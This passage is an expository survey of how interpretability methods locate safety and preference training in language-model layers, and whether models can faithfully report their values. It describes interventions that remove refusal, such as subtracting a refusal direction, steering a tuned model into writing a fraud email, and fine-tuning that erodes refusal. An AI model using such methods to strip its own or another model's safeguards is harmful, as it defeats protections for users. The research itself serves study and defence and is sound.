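# Where safety and preference training sit in a language model's layers, and whether that limits introspection on values

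## Layers, post-training and what counts as introspection

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers train one in two phases. Pretraining fits the network to a very large body of text and produces the base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training covers all later training and turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions, favours some kinds of answer over others and declines certain requests.

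Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of neural networks, have tried to locate the changes that safety and preference training make in a language model. Other researchers have asked whether a model can accurately describe its own dispositions. Recent experiments connect the two questions. They suggest that a model may misdescribe a preference because training has put it where the parts of the network that produce self-descriptions cannot access it. Here, a model's "values" are its stable dispositions to choose, refuse or rank options, as shown by its behaviour, and the term implies nothing about whether the model has experiences.

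### Layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that run in a fixed order. GPT-3 (2020) has 96 layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stack in terms of the residual stream, a vector that the network keeps for each token. The vector starts as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the latest token's vector into scores for possible next tokens.

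Each layer has two parts, an attention part and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Writing $h_i$ for the stream at token $i$, one can put the two steps, which *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) sets out in more detail, as

$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \mathrm{Attention}(h_1,\dots,h_i), \qquad h_i \leftarrow h_i + \mathrm{MLP}(h_i).$$

Attention moves information between tokens. Several attention heads run in parallel. Each head assigns a weight to the current token and each one before it, takes the weighted sum of what it reads from their streams, and writes the result into the current token's stream. The MLP then transforms each token's stream using only what is already in it.

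Because layers only add, whatever layer 10 writes is still there at layer 30 unless a layer in between removes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that a few neurons and heads do remove information. Finding information at layer 30 therefore does not show which layer wrote it. Layer 10 also cannot use what layer 30 computes for the same token. Attention does not change this, since a head at layer 3 sees only the layer 3 versions of earlier tokens, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out. The result of a late computation reaches the early layers only after the model has output a token and read it back as input.

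A model's weights are the numbers set by training, and its activations are the values it computes from a particular input using those weights. Since models differ in their number of layers, it often helps to give depth as a fraction. For example, layer 16 of 32 and layer 32 of 64 are both at a depth of 0.5.

### What post-training rewards

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the base model further on examples of good answers. Preference training comes next. Its standard form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) still describes as the dominant method for alignment. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people will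 prefer. They then use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving far from the fine-tuned model it started as. Safety training mostly uses the same methods with different data, such as demonstrations of refusals or pairs in which the refusal is labelled as better.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, does without the separate reward model. The derivation starts from the RLHF objective itself. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drift, the best possible model has a known form: it takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. Solving for the reward gives

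$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the frozen reference and $Z(x)$ the rescaling factor. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ cheaply. But the usual statistical model of human comparisons depends only on the difference between two rewards, and in the difference $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that one can minimise directly on pairs of a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. Write $\Delta(y)$ for the distance that the log-probability of an answer has moved from its value under the reference model:

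$$\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

The loss, averaged over all the pairs, is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l))\big)\big].$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The loss is lower when the model favors the preferred answer over the rejected one more strongly than the reference model does. At the start of training the two models are identical, so both values of $\Delta$ are zero and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss on that pair to about 0.63. Each update gives more weight to pairs that the model still orders wrongly. Because DPO trains the model to rank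 answers, the loss can fall even while the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the probability of the rejected one drops faster.

This loss depends only on the probabilities of answers, not on which layers change to produce them, so experiments are needed to find where the changes occur. The loss also does not require any training sentences in which the model describes its preferences, so if a tuned model can describe them, that ability must come from somewhere else.

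Many of the experiments use a cheaper way of changing the weights, the low-rank adapter or LoRA, from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. Take a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. Instead of altering $W$, one freezes it and trains two thin matrices, $B$ with $d$ rows and $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows and $k$ columns, so that the layer computes with

$$W + BA.$$

The rank $r$ is small. For a square matrix of width 12,288, the width of GPT-3, a rank of 8 means training about 197,000 numbers instead of 151 million. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model at first behaves exactly like the original. After training, one can add $BA$ to $W$ permanently or remove it. Adapters are therefore useful for studying depth, because an experimenter can choose which layers get one and later remove them one layer at a time to see which behaviour disappears.

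### Three meanings of "where a value sits"

Suppose someone asks for an email that will trick pensioners into giving up their bank details. The base model writes the email, and the tuned model declines. Both models have 32 layers, and three researchers try to find where in the tuned model the refusal sits (the numbers are invented).

One of them compares the weights of the two models and finds that every layer has changed a little, with the largest changes in layers 24 to 30. Her colleague trains a probe, a small classifier that reads one layer's activations, to tell fraudulent requests from honest ones, and it succeeds from layer 9 onwards. A third researcher subtracts a vector from the residual stream at each layer in turn while the model runs. The tuned model writes the email after all when she does this at layer 14, but the same subtraction has no effect at layer 28.

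All three can be right. Pretraining text contains many examples of fraud and of people objecting to it, so the base model may already separate the two kinds of request, and the probe would then succeed at layer 9 in both models. Post-training may have done little more than attach a refusal to that existing distinction. The large changes in layers 24 to 30 might affect the refusal's wording and tone. The subtraction works at layer 14 because the later layers have not yet used the distinction, but by layer 28 they have used it to start writing a refusal into the stream.

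So "where a value sits" can mean the layers whose weights changed, the layers whose activations carry the distinction, or the layers where an intervention changes behaviour. Each measure can mislead. A large change in weights may not affect the behaviour being studied. Activations may carry information that no later layer uses. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge caution in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network. Interventions come closest to showing cause, but adding a vector to the residual stream at layer 14 may trigger a behaviour that is normally caused elsewhere in the network. Comparing the two models' activations on the same prompt can also mislead, because they will start to differ at the first layer whose weights changed, even if the change is trivial.

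One experiment shows part of this gap. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) taught a 32-billion-parameter model artificial preferences through adapters on all of its layers. Judged by which weights changed, the preferences were in every layer. But when they estimated how much each layer contributed to the model's choices, the contributions peaked at layer 38 of 64 in one group of models and at layer 49 in another, or about 0.59 and 0.77 of the way up.

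### When a self-report counts as introspection

A self-report is a statement by a model about its own nature, workings or behaviour. Models readily produce self-reports, and many are false. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe how it had done so. The description included reading the poem aloud several times, which the system could not do. Human writers describe their work this way, and the training data contains many such descriptions.

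A self-report is faithful if it matches the model's behaviour, even where that behaviour departs from what its trainers wanted. If a model's choices between hotels depend heavily on noise and hardly at all on price, a faithful report gives noise a large weight and price a small one. Atkinson and colleagues measure faithfulness as the correlation between the weights they infer from a model's choices and the weights the model states.

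Faithfulness is not enough, because a report can be true by luck or by rote. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer-based language model because its training included that sentence. A grounded report depends causally on the internal state it describes, so changing the state changes the report. Atkinson and colleagues make this requirement testable for preferences by asking whether the report and the behaviour share a cause inside the network. They use "introspection" only for self-reports that are both faithful and grounded, which is also its meaning here.

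Grounding is hard to establish. If a model is trained to have a new disposition and its self-description changes to match, the description still may not depend on the disposition. Morris and Plunkett (2025) call this causal bypassing in *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing*. For example, training a model to take risks might produce the risk-taking and, by a separate route, the statement "I take risks". The statement would be accurate because of the training, but it would not depend on the disposition. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that ordinary supervised fine-tuning on an introspection task led to such a bypass, and that intervening on the model during training reduced it.

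Other definitions are looser or stricter. Comșa and Shanahan accept any accurate report that is causally linked to the internal state, even if the link runs through the model's own output. Their example is sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's text is. A model may infer the setting from what it has just written. Lindsey rules this out by requiring, on top of accuracy and grounding, that the state influence the report internally, not through text the model has produced. Lindsey also requires that the model represent the state as its own before reporting it. If an experimenter pushes a model's neurons towards the word "love", the model may answer "I am thinking about love" merely because "love" was the most likely way to finish the sentence. That answer would fail the last requirement, and Lindsey's own experiments offer only indirect evidence that models can meet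 it.

A further condition for introspection is privileged access, which means that the model has information about itself that an outside observer of its inputs and outputs lacks. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, argue that without this condition the word introspection loses its practical point. Someone who reads a thermometer and announces that they have a fever has correctly reported an internal state, but anyone else in the room could have done the same. Their definition requires the model's way of getting the information to be more reliable than any available to a third party using the same amount of computation or less. They tested whether four models available in mid-2025 could judge their own sampling temperature. When asked for a "crazy" sentence, the models nearly always called their temperature high, regardless of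 its actual value. They also judged their own temperature no better than that of other models.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that results elsewhere are mixed. In an experiment by Binder and colleagues, a model fine-tuned to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) object that the experiment trained the model to introspect, so it cannot show that the model already had the ability. They also argue that privileged access is necessary but not sufficient for introspection in a strong sense, because every answer a model gives is a readout of its internal states. A model that labels a film review as positive is reading its own representation of the review, and nobody calls that introspection. They require a second process that examines the one producing the answer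 and has its own mechanisms and ways of failing.

That demand is reasonable if the claim is that models monitor themselves. Faithfulness and grounding together are a weaker standard, but they already provide much of what we need to decide whether to trust a model's account of its values, since a grounded report should stay accurate when the disposition changes or the situation is new.

### Can a report use a preference stored at a given depth?

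Suppose that a trained preference first appears in a model's activations at layer $p$, and that the layers that produce statements about the model read from the residual stream around layer $q$. If $p$ is smaller than $q$, those layers can use the preference, though they may not. If $p$ is larger than $q$, they can't use it while the network is processing that token, but the layers above $p$ can still use it to choose between two options. The model would then choose consistently but describe its choices badly, without any disposition to conceal them.

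This picture is too simple in some respects. Self-description may draw on many layers, and no one has shown that it happens at a single depth. A preference stored in late layers can also affect a report in other ways. A model that has already made several choices in a conversation can infer its preference from the transcript, as any reader could. The resulting report can be faithful, but it fails Lindsey's test of internality. Training may also have planted a second, separate copy of the information at a depth more accessible to self-description. A report based on that copy can be faithful too, but it fails the test of grounding. Early storage doesn't guarantee access either. A preference between hotels may enter the activations only when the prompt contains hotels to choose between, in which case a model asked a general question about its taste would have no preference to read at any layer.

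Atkinson and colleagues hypothesize that a model can report a preference faithfully once training has stored it early enough for the model's existing machinery to put it into words. If so, confining the same preference, learned from the same choices, to earlier layers should improve the model's account of it.

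## How probing, ablation and patching locate a trained behaviour

Testing that hypothesis requires finding the layer where a preference sits, and the result depends a good deal on the method.

### Linear probes

A probe needs labelled prompts. To find where a model separates fraudulent from honest requests, one runs it on a few hundred of each and saves the residual stream at layer $\ell$, often at the last token of the prompt. One then fits a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ so that

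$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w^\top h_\ell + b)$$

comes out near 1 for fraudulent requests and near 0 for honest ones, and measures the accuracy on requests held back from the fitting. Doing this at every layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth. High accuracy at layer 9 means that a linear function of layer 9's activations can separate the two kinds of request, though later layers may make no use of it. The layer where accuracy first rises is more telling than the layers where it stays high.

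Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, uses a cruder probe that compares a base model with its tuned version. For each prompt, Chaudhury measures how far the tuned model's activations have moved from the base model's at each layer, $\lVert h_\ell^{\text{tuned}} - h_\ell^{\text{base}} \rVert$, and fits a line that predicts the model's preference for the better of two answers from that distance. A second regression, the lasso, uses the distances at all layers together and penalises non-zero coefficients, so that only the most predictive layers keep one. The distance ignores direction, so a layer that changed only the model's tone could score as high as one that changed its choices. A difference that enters the residual stream at one layer also usually persists at the next, so the distances at neighbouring layers tend to rise and fall together. When they do, the lasso often keeps one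 layer and drops its neighbours more or less arbitrarily.

Patching, which replaces activations instead of reading them, can show that a structure found in the activations contributes little to performance. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), a base model scored 36.3% on a task and a fine-tuned version did much better. Copying the fine-tuned model's coordinates in the Fourier plane, one plane of the activation space, into the base model raised its accuracy only to 37.3%, so that plane accounted for little of the improvement. Copying a low-dimensional part of the difference between the two models' activations raised it to 73.0%, and 16 directions were enough to recover 91% to 94% of the fine-tuned model's performance.

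The logit lens decodes an intermediate layer by applying the model's final output matrix to it. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes vectors that change a model's behaviour even though the logit lens cannot decode them. Failing to decode a behaviour from a layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer is irrelevant.

### Ablation

Ablation removes something from the network, and the experimenter watches which behaviour goes with it. Zero ablation replaces the output of a layer, an attention head or a neuron with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset. One can also remove a single direction and leave the rest of the stream alone. If $\hat{r}$ is a vector of length 1 that points along the direction, the stream becomes

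$$h' = h - (\hat{r}^\top h)\,\hat{r}.$$

If the model stops refusing after this subtraction but still answers ordinary questions well, the direction was necessary for refusal on those prompts. Checking ordinary questions matters because a badly damaged model also stops refusing.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that ablation is imprecise. When a model completes "The Colosseum is in", its activations represent the prompt's language, the landmark's identity and the fact that the sentence is about a location. An ablation that destroys any one of these can spoil the answer. Zero also has no special meaning in the network, and *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, includes a warning that zero ablation by construction puts the network into states outside its normal range. Later layers then receive inputs unlike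 those they received in training.

Ablation can also make an important component look unimportant. In one well-studied case, a model is given "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" and certain attention heads supply "Mary". When researchers ablated one of those heads, a backup head that normally does little supplied the name instead. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) named this compensation in *The Hydra Effect* and, according to Heimersheim and Nanda, found that it restored about 70% of the ablated component's contribution. At that rate, a layer that adds 2 to a score would seem to add only 0.6. Ranking layers by ablation can therefore put a layer with good backups below a less important one that has none.

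### Activation patching from one model to another

Activation patching replaces activations with others from a second run instead of destroying them. It usually uses one model and two prompts, and *PatchLens* (2026) describes it as three passes through the network. In the first pass, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". In the second, it completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In the third, the experimenter reruns the Colosseum prompt but swaps in the activation from the Eiffel Tower run at one layer and one token. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the landmarks. Everything the two prompts share, such as the language and grammar, stays in place.

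For post-training, one keeps the prompt fixed and changes the model. The experimenter runs the tuned model on a prompt, saves its activations at layer $\ell$, and writes them into the base model as it processes the same text. Both models need the same architecture. Chaudhury scores the result on pairs of answers that people have ranked, using the margin between the preferred answer $y^+$ and the rejected answer $y^-$:

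$$M = \log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x).$$

The effect of layer $\ell$ is the change that the patch makes to the base model's margin,

$$E_\ell = M(\text{base with tuned } h_\ell) - M(\text{base}),$$

and researchers often divide this by $M(\text{tuned}) - M(\text{base})$, so that a value of 1 means that the patch carried over the whole effect of tuning.

Log-probabilities are a good measure because a transformer's last step is close to linear, so whatever a layer adds to the residual stream changes the difference between two tokens' scores by a roughly fixed amount. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a token's score can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started, so the same contribution can look trivial in one layer and decisive in another when measured in probabilities. Yes-or-no measures such as accuracy are even worse for exploration,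 because they attribute the whole effect to whichever component pushes the model over a threshold.

The margin between the preferred and rejected answers can rise because the preferred answer became more likely or because the rejected one became less likely, and a patch that merely damages the model can cause the latter. The risk is greater with whole answers, because an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. A patch that makes every token slightly less likely lowers the longer answer's total more, so if the rejected answer is longer, the margin rises and the damage can be mistaken for alignment. Reporting the two log-probabilities separately shows how each one changed.

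Patching also works in the other direction, from the base model into the tuned one. Writing tuned activations into the base model tests whether they are sufficient to produce the behaviour, while writing base activations into the tuned model tests whether the tuned activations they replace are necessary. An experimenter who patches in only one direction can miss every component that matters. If a refusal requires two components to be active together, patching either one into the base model does nothing because the other is still missing, but replacing either one in the tuned model with its base version stops the refusal. If each component is enough alone, patching either one into the base model produces the refusal, but replacing only one in the tuned model changes nothing.

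*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared metrics and ways of corrupting prompts, using models of up to 6 billion parameters, and found that these choices could lead to different conclusions about the same model.

### The same change can look "middle" or "late"

How much a patch carries over depends heavily on whether it copies a layer's own output or the whole residual stream. To illustrate, an invented model has four layers, and its margin is the sum of what each layer adds. The base model's margin is 0. Tuning adds 0, 2, 1 and 0 at layers 1 to 4, so the tuned model's margin is 3.

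| Layer | Tuned layer's own output copied into base: margin | Tuned stream after the layer copied into base: margin | Base stream after the layer copied into tuned: margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Copying each layer's own output gives the amount tuning added there. Copying the whole stream at all tokens after each layer gives 0, 2, 3 and 3, because the stream after layer 3 already contains what layer 2 wrote, and the stream after layer 4 contains everything. In the reverse experiment, overwriting the tuned model's stream after layer 1 removes nothing, because the tuned layers 2 and 3 still add their 2 and 1. Overwriting it after layer 2 removes the 2, but layer 3 still adds its 1. Overwriting it after layer 3 removes both.

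Someone who looks for the highest value would call this preference "middle" on the first measure and "late" on the second, although layer 4 contributes nothing. Two studies of preference training can therefore report different depths even when they agree on the facts. A whole-stream curve is better read by how much it changes at each layer. Here it rises from 0 to 2 at layer 2 and from 2 to 3 at layer 3, and the changes down the last column give the same answer. In a real network these changes are only a rough guide, because each layer responds to what earlier layers have written, but they are still a better guide than the height of the curve.

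The table assumes that the patch covers every token; if it covers only some, the result depends on which ones. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared base models with their supervised fine-tuned versions on textbook summaries, patching activations either at the text tokens or at the tokens after them. In OLMo 2, an openly released model, the score under study was −0.12 before fine-tuning and −0.50 after. Patching the fine-tuned model's activations at the text tokens into the base model left its score between −0.17 and −0.05 at all 12 layers tested, so the text tokens carried none of the change. In Apertus, another open model, the same patch transferred between 22% and 46% of the change at layers 2 to 12 and none from layer 14 onwards, presumably because the relevant information had already reached the later tokens.

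Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, studied the division between tokens for 12 trained behaviours in three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. While a model writes, each new token attends to stored vectors, called keys and values, from the tokens before it. They copied this store from a fine-tuned model into its base model and let the base model write the answer. Habits such as always answering in German transferred, and so, to a substantial degree, did dispositions such as sycophancy. Skills such as extracting data into a fixed format mostly did not. One version of Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on bad medical advice, gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The base model gave none on its own, but it gave them 4.8% of the time when it used the fine-tuned model's store throughout.

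Much of the effect came from a few tokens, including the last token of the prompt and the chat-format markers, which were the same in every training example. A study that patches only the tokens of the answer may therefore miss most of a disposition. Because the store covers all layers, the experiment shows which tokens carry a disposition but not which layers. The pattern may also depend on the training method, since models relied less on the store when fine-tuning used higher learning rates or updated all the weights instead of adapters.

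### Copying weights

Activation patching finds where a trained difference acts, while copying weights between models can find which weights training changed to produce it. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) replace chosen weight matrices in a base model with those from a safety-trained model of the same architecture, then measure the percentage of harmful requests that the hybrid refuses. They test only requests that the safety-trained model refuses and the base model answers, so every refusal is caused by the transplanted weights. This filtering makes small effects easier to see, but the percentages do not describe how the hybrid would treat harmful requests in general.

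Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, do the same for single attention heads and single neurons. They first find a direction in the activations of a middle-to-late layer that stands for following a certain instruction, such as writing only in capital letters. Their score $F$ measures how closely a model's activations line up with it. The effect of a component $c$, averaged over prompts, is then

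$$E_w(c) = \frac{F(\text{base with } c\text{'s tuned weights}) - F(\text{base})}{F(\text{tuned}) - F(\text{base})}.$$

Copying weights can give a different result from activation patching, as a change to the four-layer model shows. Suppose tuning left layer 3's weights unchanged, and layer 3 adds 1 to the margin only because it amplifies what layer 2 writes. Copying layer 3's output from the tuned model into the base model still raises the margin by 1, but copying its weights has no effect because they are the same in both models. Copying layer 2's weights raises the margin by the full 3, because the base model's layer 3 then amplifies the new signal.

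Sun and colleagues found this kind of split in real models. For the capital-letters instruction in Llama-3.2-3B, activation patching identified attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching identified neurons in shallow layers, and the two lists overlapped little. Ablating a few of the heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of it, and restoring the shallow neurons recovered much more. The researchers also traced which neurons supplied the 20 most important heads. Across six instructions, these neurons had an average overlap of about 35% with those found by weight patching. They conclude that the shallow neurons form the signal and the heads collect and route it. The overlap only partly supports that account, and the behaviours are simple formatting rules, so it is an open question whether a preference between kinds of answer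 has the same structure.

### Estimating many patches at once

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component, and a model has hundreds of thousands of neurons. Attribution patching replaces those runs with a gradient. If $a_c$ is the activation of component $c$, the effect of changing it from its base value to its tuned value is approximately

$$E(c) \approx \big(a_c^{\text{tuned}} - a_c^{\text{base}}\big)^\top \frac{\partial M}{\partial a_c},$$

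with the gradient taken in the base model. One run of each model and one backward pass supply everything in this formula for all components together. The version for weights multiplies the change in each weight by the gradient for that weight and adds up the products.

The approximation assumes that the margin changes linearly between the base value and the tuned value, so it fails where the change isn't linear. For example, if a neuron is off in the base model, a small change to its input may have no effect, so the gradient is zero, even though the full change would switch the neuron on.

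Sun and colleagues compared exact patching with a faster approximation based on gradients. Patching every neuron of Llama-3.2-3B exactly took about 25 hours, while the gradient method took 6 seconds. For Llama-2-13B, the times were about 20 days and 28 seconds. The two methods agreed on 80% of the top 1,000 neurons in the 3-billion-parameter model, but on only 53% at 8 billion and 49% at 13 billion. For attention heads, agreement stayed near two thirds at all three sizes. Gradient scores are good enough to choose candidates for exact patching, but in a larger model, about half the neurons chosen by gradients alone could be wrong.

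### Parts that do not add up

All these methods become harder to interpret when components interact. Zong and colleagues divided the MLP layers of a 28-layer model into seven blocks and transplanted them one after another, choosing at each step the block that added the most refusals. The hybrid model refused 64 of 100 harmful requests with six blocks transplanted and 61 with all seven.

Three requests out of 100 is a small difference, and the six-block set's score is biased upward because the procedure chose that set for scoring well on those same requests. The other searches give stronger evidence. In five of the six run on smaller sets of requests, adding a block lowered the number of refusals at some point, and it was not always the same block. If the blocks' effects simply added up, a block that lowered refusals in one combination would lower them in every combination. Refusal counts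 also hide detail, because each refusal is a yes-or-no outcome. In a second pair of models, no single block produced more than 2 refusals on a set of 30 requests, while all eight together produced 21. The blocks could truly interact, or they could make eight small contributions that cross the threshold for refusing only when combined. A continuous score such as the margin would help to tell these apart.

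A hybrid of two models may also do things that neither model does alone. In *Represented but misread*, the Apertus base model scored 0.43 and the fine-tuned model −0.04. When the base model received the fine-tuned model's activations for the tokens after the text, its score at layer 12 fell to −0.48, far below the fine-tuned model's own score. A patch that recovers more than 100% of an effect has evidently done something other than restore it. Less extreme results may contain the same kind of artefact undetected, which is a reason to run controls, such as patching in random activations or copying a model's own activations back into itself.

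### Locating a behaviour and changing it

The layer where a behaviour sits may not be the best place to change it. Early evidence for this came from work on factual knowledge. In causal tracing, researchers add noise to a prompt's embeddings until the model can no longer recall a fact, then restore the original activations piece by piece to see which ones bring the fact back. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that the layer identified this way is not necessarily the best one to edit for changing the fact.

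The four-layer model shows how that can happen. One could remove its preference by undoing the changes at layers 2 and 3, but altering layer 4 to subtract 3 from the margin would work just as well, even though tuning didn't change that layer. So a successful edit at a given layer is poor evidence that training put the behaviour there, and a failed edit doesn't show that the behaviour is elsewhere.

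Later work has tested steering, which adds a vector to the residual stream to push a model towards some behaviour. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) studied up to 36 models and tried methods based on activation patching on models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. One method uses patching to find the attention heads that matter most when a model learns a task, such as naming a country's capital, from examples in its prompt. It sums those heads' average outputs into a vector and inserts the vector at a single layer when the prompt contains no examples. With the default settings, only 20% of the combinations of model and task reached 90% of the accuracy that five examples give. A long search over the layer, the number of heads and the strength of the vector raised that share to 52%.

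The best layer varied widely across models and tasks. In some cases, a task also depended on many more heads than the handful assumed. For capitals in one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the vector had no effect until it included 128 heads, about a tenth of the total, and it kept improving up to 512. Using large sets of heads helped post-trained models more than their base versions, which may mean that post-training spreads information more widely. A result about depth from one model therefore needs to be repeated in others before it supports a general claim.

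*Steerable but Not Decodable* found substantial overlap between the layers where patching had its largest effect and those where steering worked best. Steering and patching both act on activations, so we would expect their results to agree more than those of tracing and weight editing. Sun and colleagues found something similar for weights. They merged several specialised models into one, using their weight-patching scores to decide which model should dominate in each component, and the merged models performed better on average than those from the other merging methods they tried. Locating a behaviour seems to be a better guide to changing it when the measurement and the intervention both act on the same kind of thing, such as activations or weights.

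Even then, the location may change during post-training. *Steerable but Not Decodable* found the overlapping layers at 12 to 18 in the base version of Llama 3.1 and at 24 to 32 in the instruction-tuned version.

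## Where refusal training sits

Refusal is easier to study than most trained behaviours because safety-trained models usually decline using one of a few stock opening phrases, so researchers can count refusals from the first few tokens. Several measurements place refusal somewhat below the middle of the network, but a study from September 2026 points to the last layers.

### A band of "safety layers"

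Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, looked for the depth at which a safety-trained model starts to process harmful requests differently from harmless ones. They put every request into the same template, so each prompt ended with the same token. That token's vector is identical for all requests when it enters the network, so any later differences can come only from information that attention brings in from the request.

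At each layer they compared the last-token vectors of pairs of requests. Write $n$ and $n'$ for two ordinary requests, $m$ for a harmful one, and $v_\ell$ for the last token's vector after layer $\ell$. Their measure is the average, over several hundred random draws, of

$$\angle\big(v_\ell(n), v_\ell(m)\big) - \angle\big(v_\ell(n), v_\ell(n')\big).$$

A positive value means there is a gap: a harmful request lies further from an ordinary one than two ordinary requests lie from each other. In four safety-trained models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, the gap stayed near zero in the first layers, grew quickly in the middle and then levelled off. The base versions of three of these models showed no noticeable gap at any layer. Li, Yao and colleagues concluded that safety training creates the layers where the gap appears, which they called safety layers.

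The result for the base models is weaker than it looks, because the angle between two activation vectors depends mostly on the directions in which activations vary most. A base model could separate harmful from ordinary requests along a few other directions without changing the angle much, and a probe would still find the distinction.

To find the edges of the band, the researchers multiplied the weights of consecutive layers by a constant and counted how many of 721 harmless but alarming-sounding requests the model then refused. They moved the edges until the effect on these refusals was greatest. Harmful requests were too insensitive a test because different edges could give the same result. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, enlarging the weights of layers 7 to 12 by a fifth cut the number of harmful requests the model was inclined to answer from 29 to 9, and so did enlarging those of layers 6 to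 12. The researchers worked with layers 7 to 12 for this model. In Llama-2-7B-chat, enlarging the weights of layers 6 to 14 raised refusals of harmless requests from 169 to 297. In Phi-3-mini, shrinking those of layers 11 to 15 by a fifth lowered them from 270 to 149. All three models have 32 layers, so the bands lie between about 20% and 50% of the way through the model.

The edges of the band are less certain than these numbers make them look. When the band in Llama-2 started at layer 5 instead of layer 6, refusals fell from 297 to 189. Li, Yao and colleagues explain such drops as dilution, in which enlarging an unrelated layer reduces the relative weight of the safety layers. But enlarging layer 5 also changes the input to every layer above it, so a drop does not show that layer 5 is unrelated to safety.

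Their fine-tuning experiment is better evidence that the safety layers matter. Further training on harmless data often erodes refusal. After ordinary fine-tuning on such data, the share of harmful requests that Llama-3 answered rose from 5.8% to 44.4%. When the researchers froze the safety layers during training, it rose only to 9.6%. Freezing other groups of consecutive layers did not preserve refusal.

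In *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) applied the scaling test to one layer at a time, raising or lowering its weights by 10% or 20%. Scaling layer 13 changed refusals of harmless requests most in Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B (a depth of 0.41), while in Qwen2.5-7B layer 18 of 28 had the largest effect (a depth of 0.64). In Llama-3, layer 13's activations were also the best for identifying harmless-looking training examples that erode refusal. However, they tested only layers from the 11th upwards because they assumed earlier ones have no part in safety, so they could not have found a peak at layers 7 to 10.

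### One direction or several

Other researchers have looked for refusal in the directions of the activation space. Given a set $H$ of harmful prompts and a set $S$ of harmless ones, the usual method subtracts one average from the other at each layer:

$$r_\ell = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h_\ell(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} h_\ell(x).$$

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that one such direction strongly controls refusal in each model they studied. According to Zong and colleagues' summary, removing the direction suppresses refusal, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests too. This is strong causal evidence, but it does not show which layers refusal sits in, because the subtraction yields a vector at every layer. One still has to find the layer where that vector is largest or has the greatest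 effect.

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) dispute that a single direction controls refusal. They describe cones of refusal directions. A cone contains every sum of positive multiples of a few basis vectors, so many directions inside it can control refusal. The difference of averages would then be only one of these directions.

How much does a single direction miss? Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, answer this for an idealised case in which safe and unsafe behaviour differ along $r$ independent directions. The difference of averages is one vector inside the $r$-dimensional space that these directions span. If $P_1$ is the projection onto that vector and $P_r$ the projection onto the whole space, the squared distance between them is

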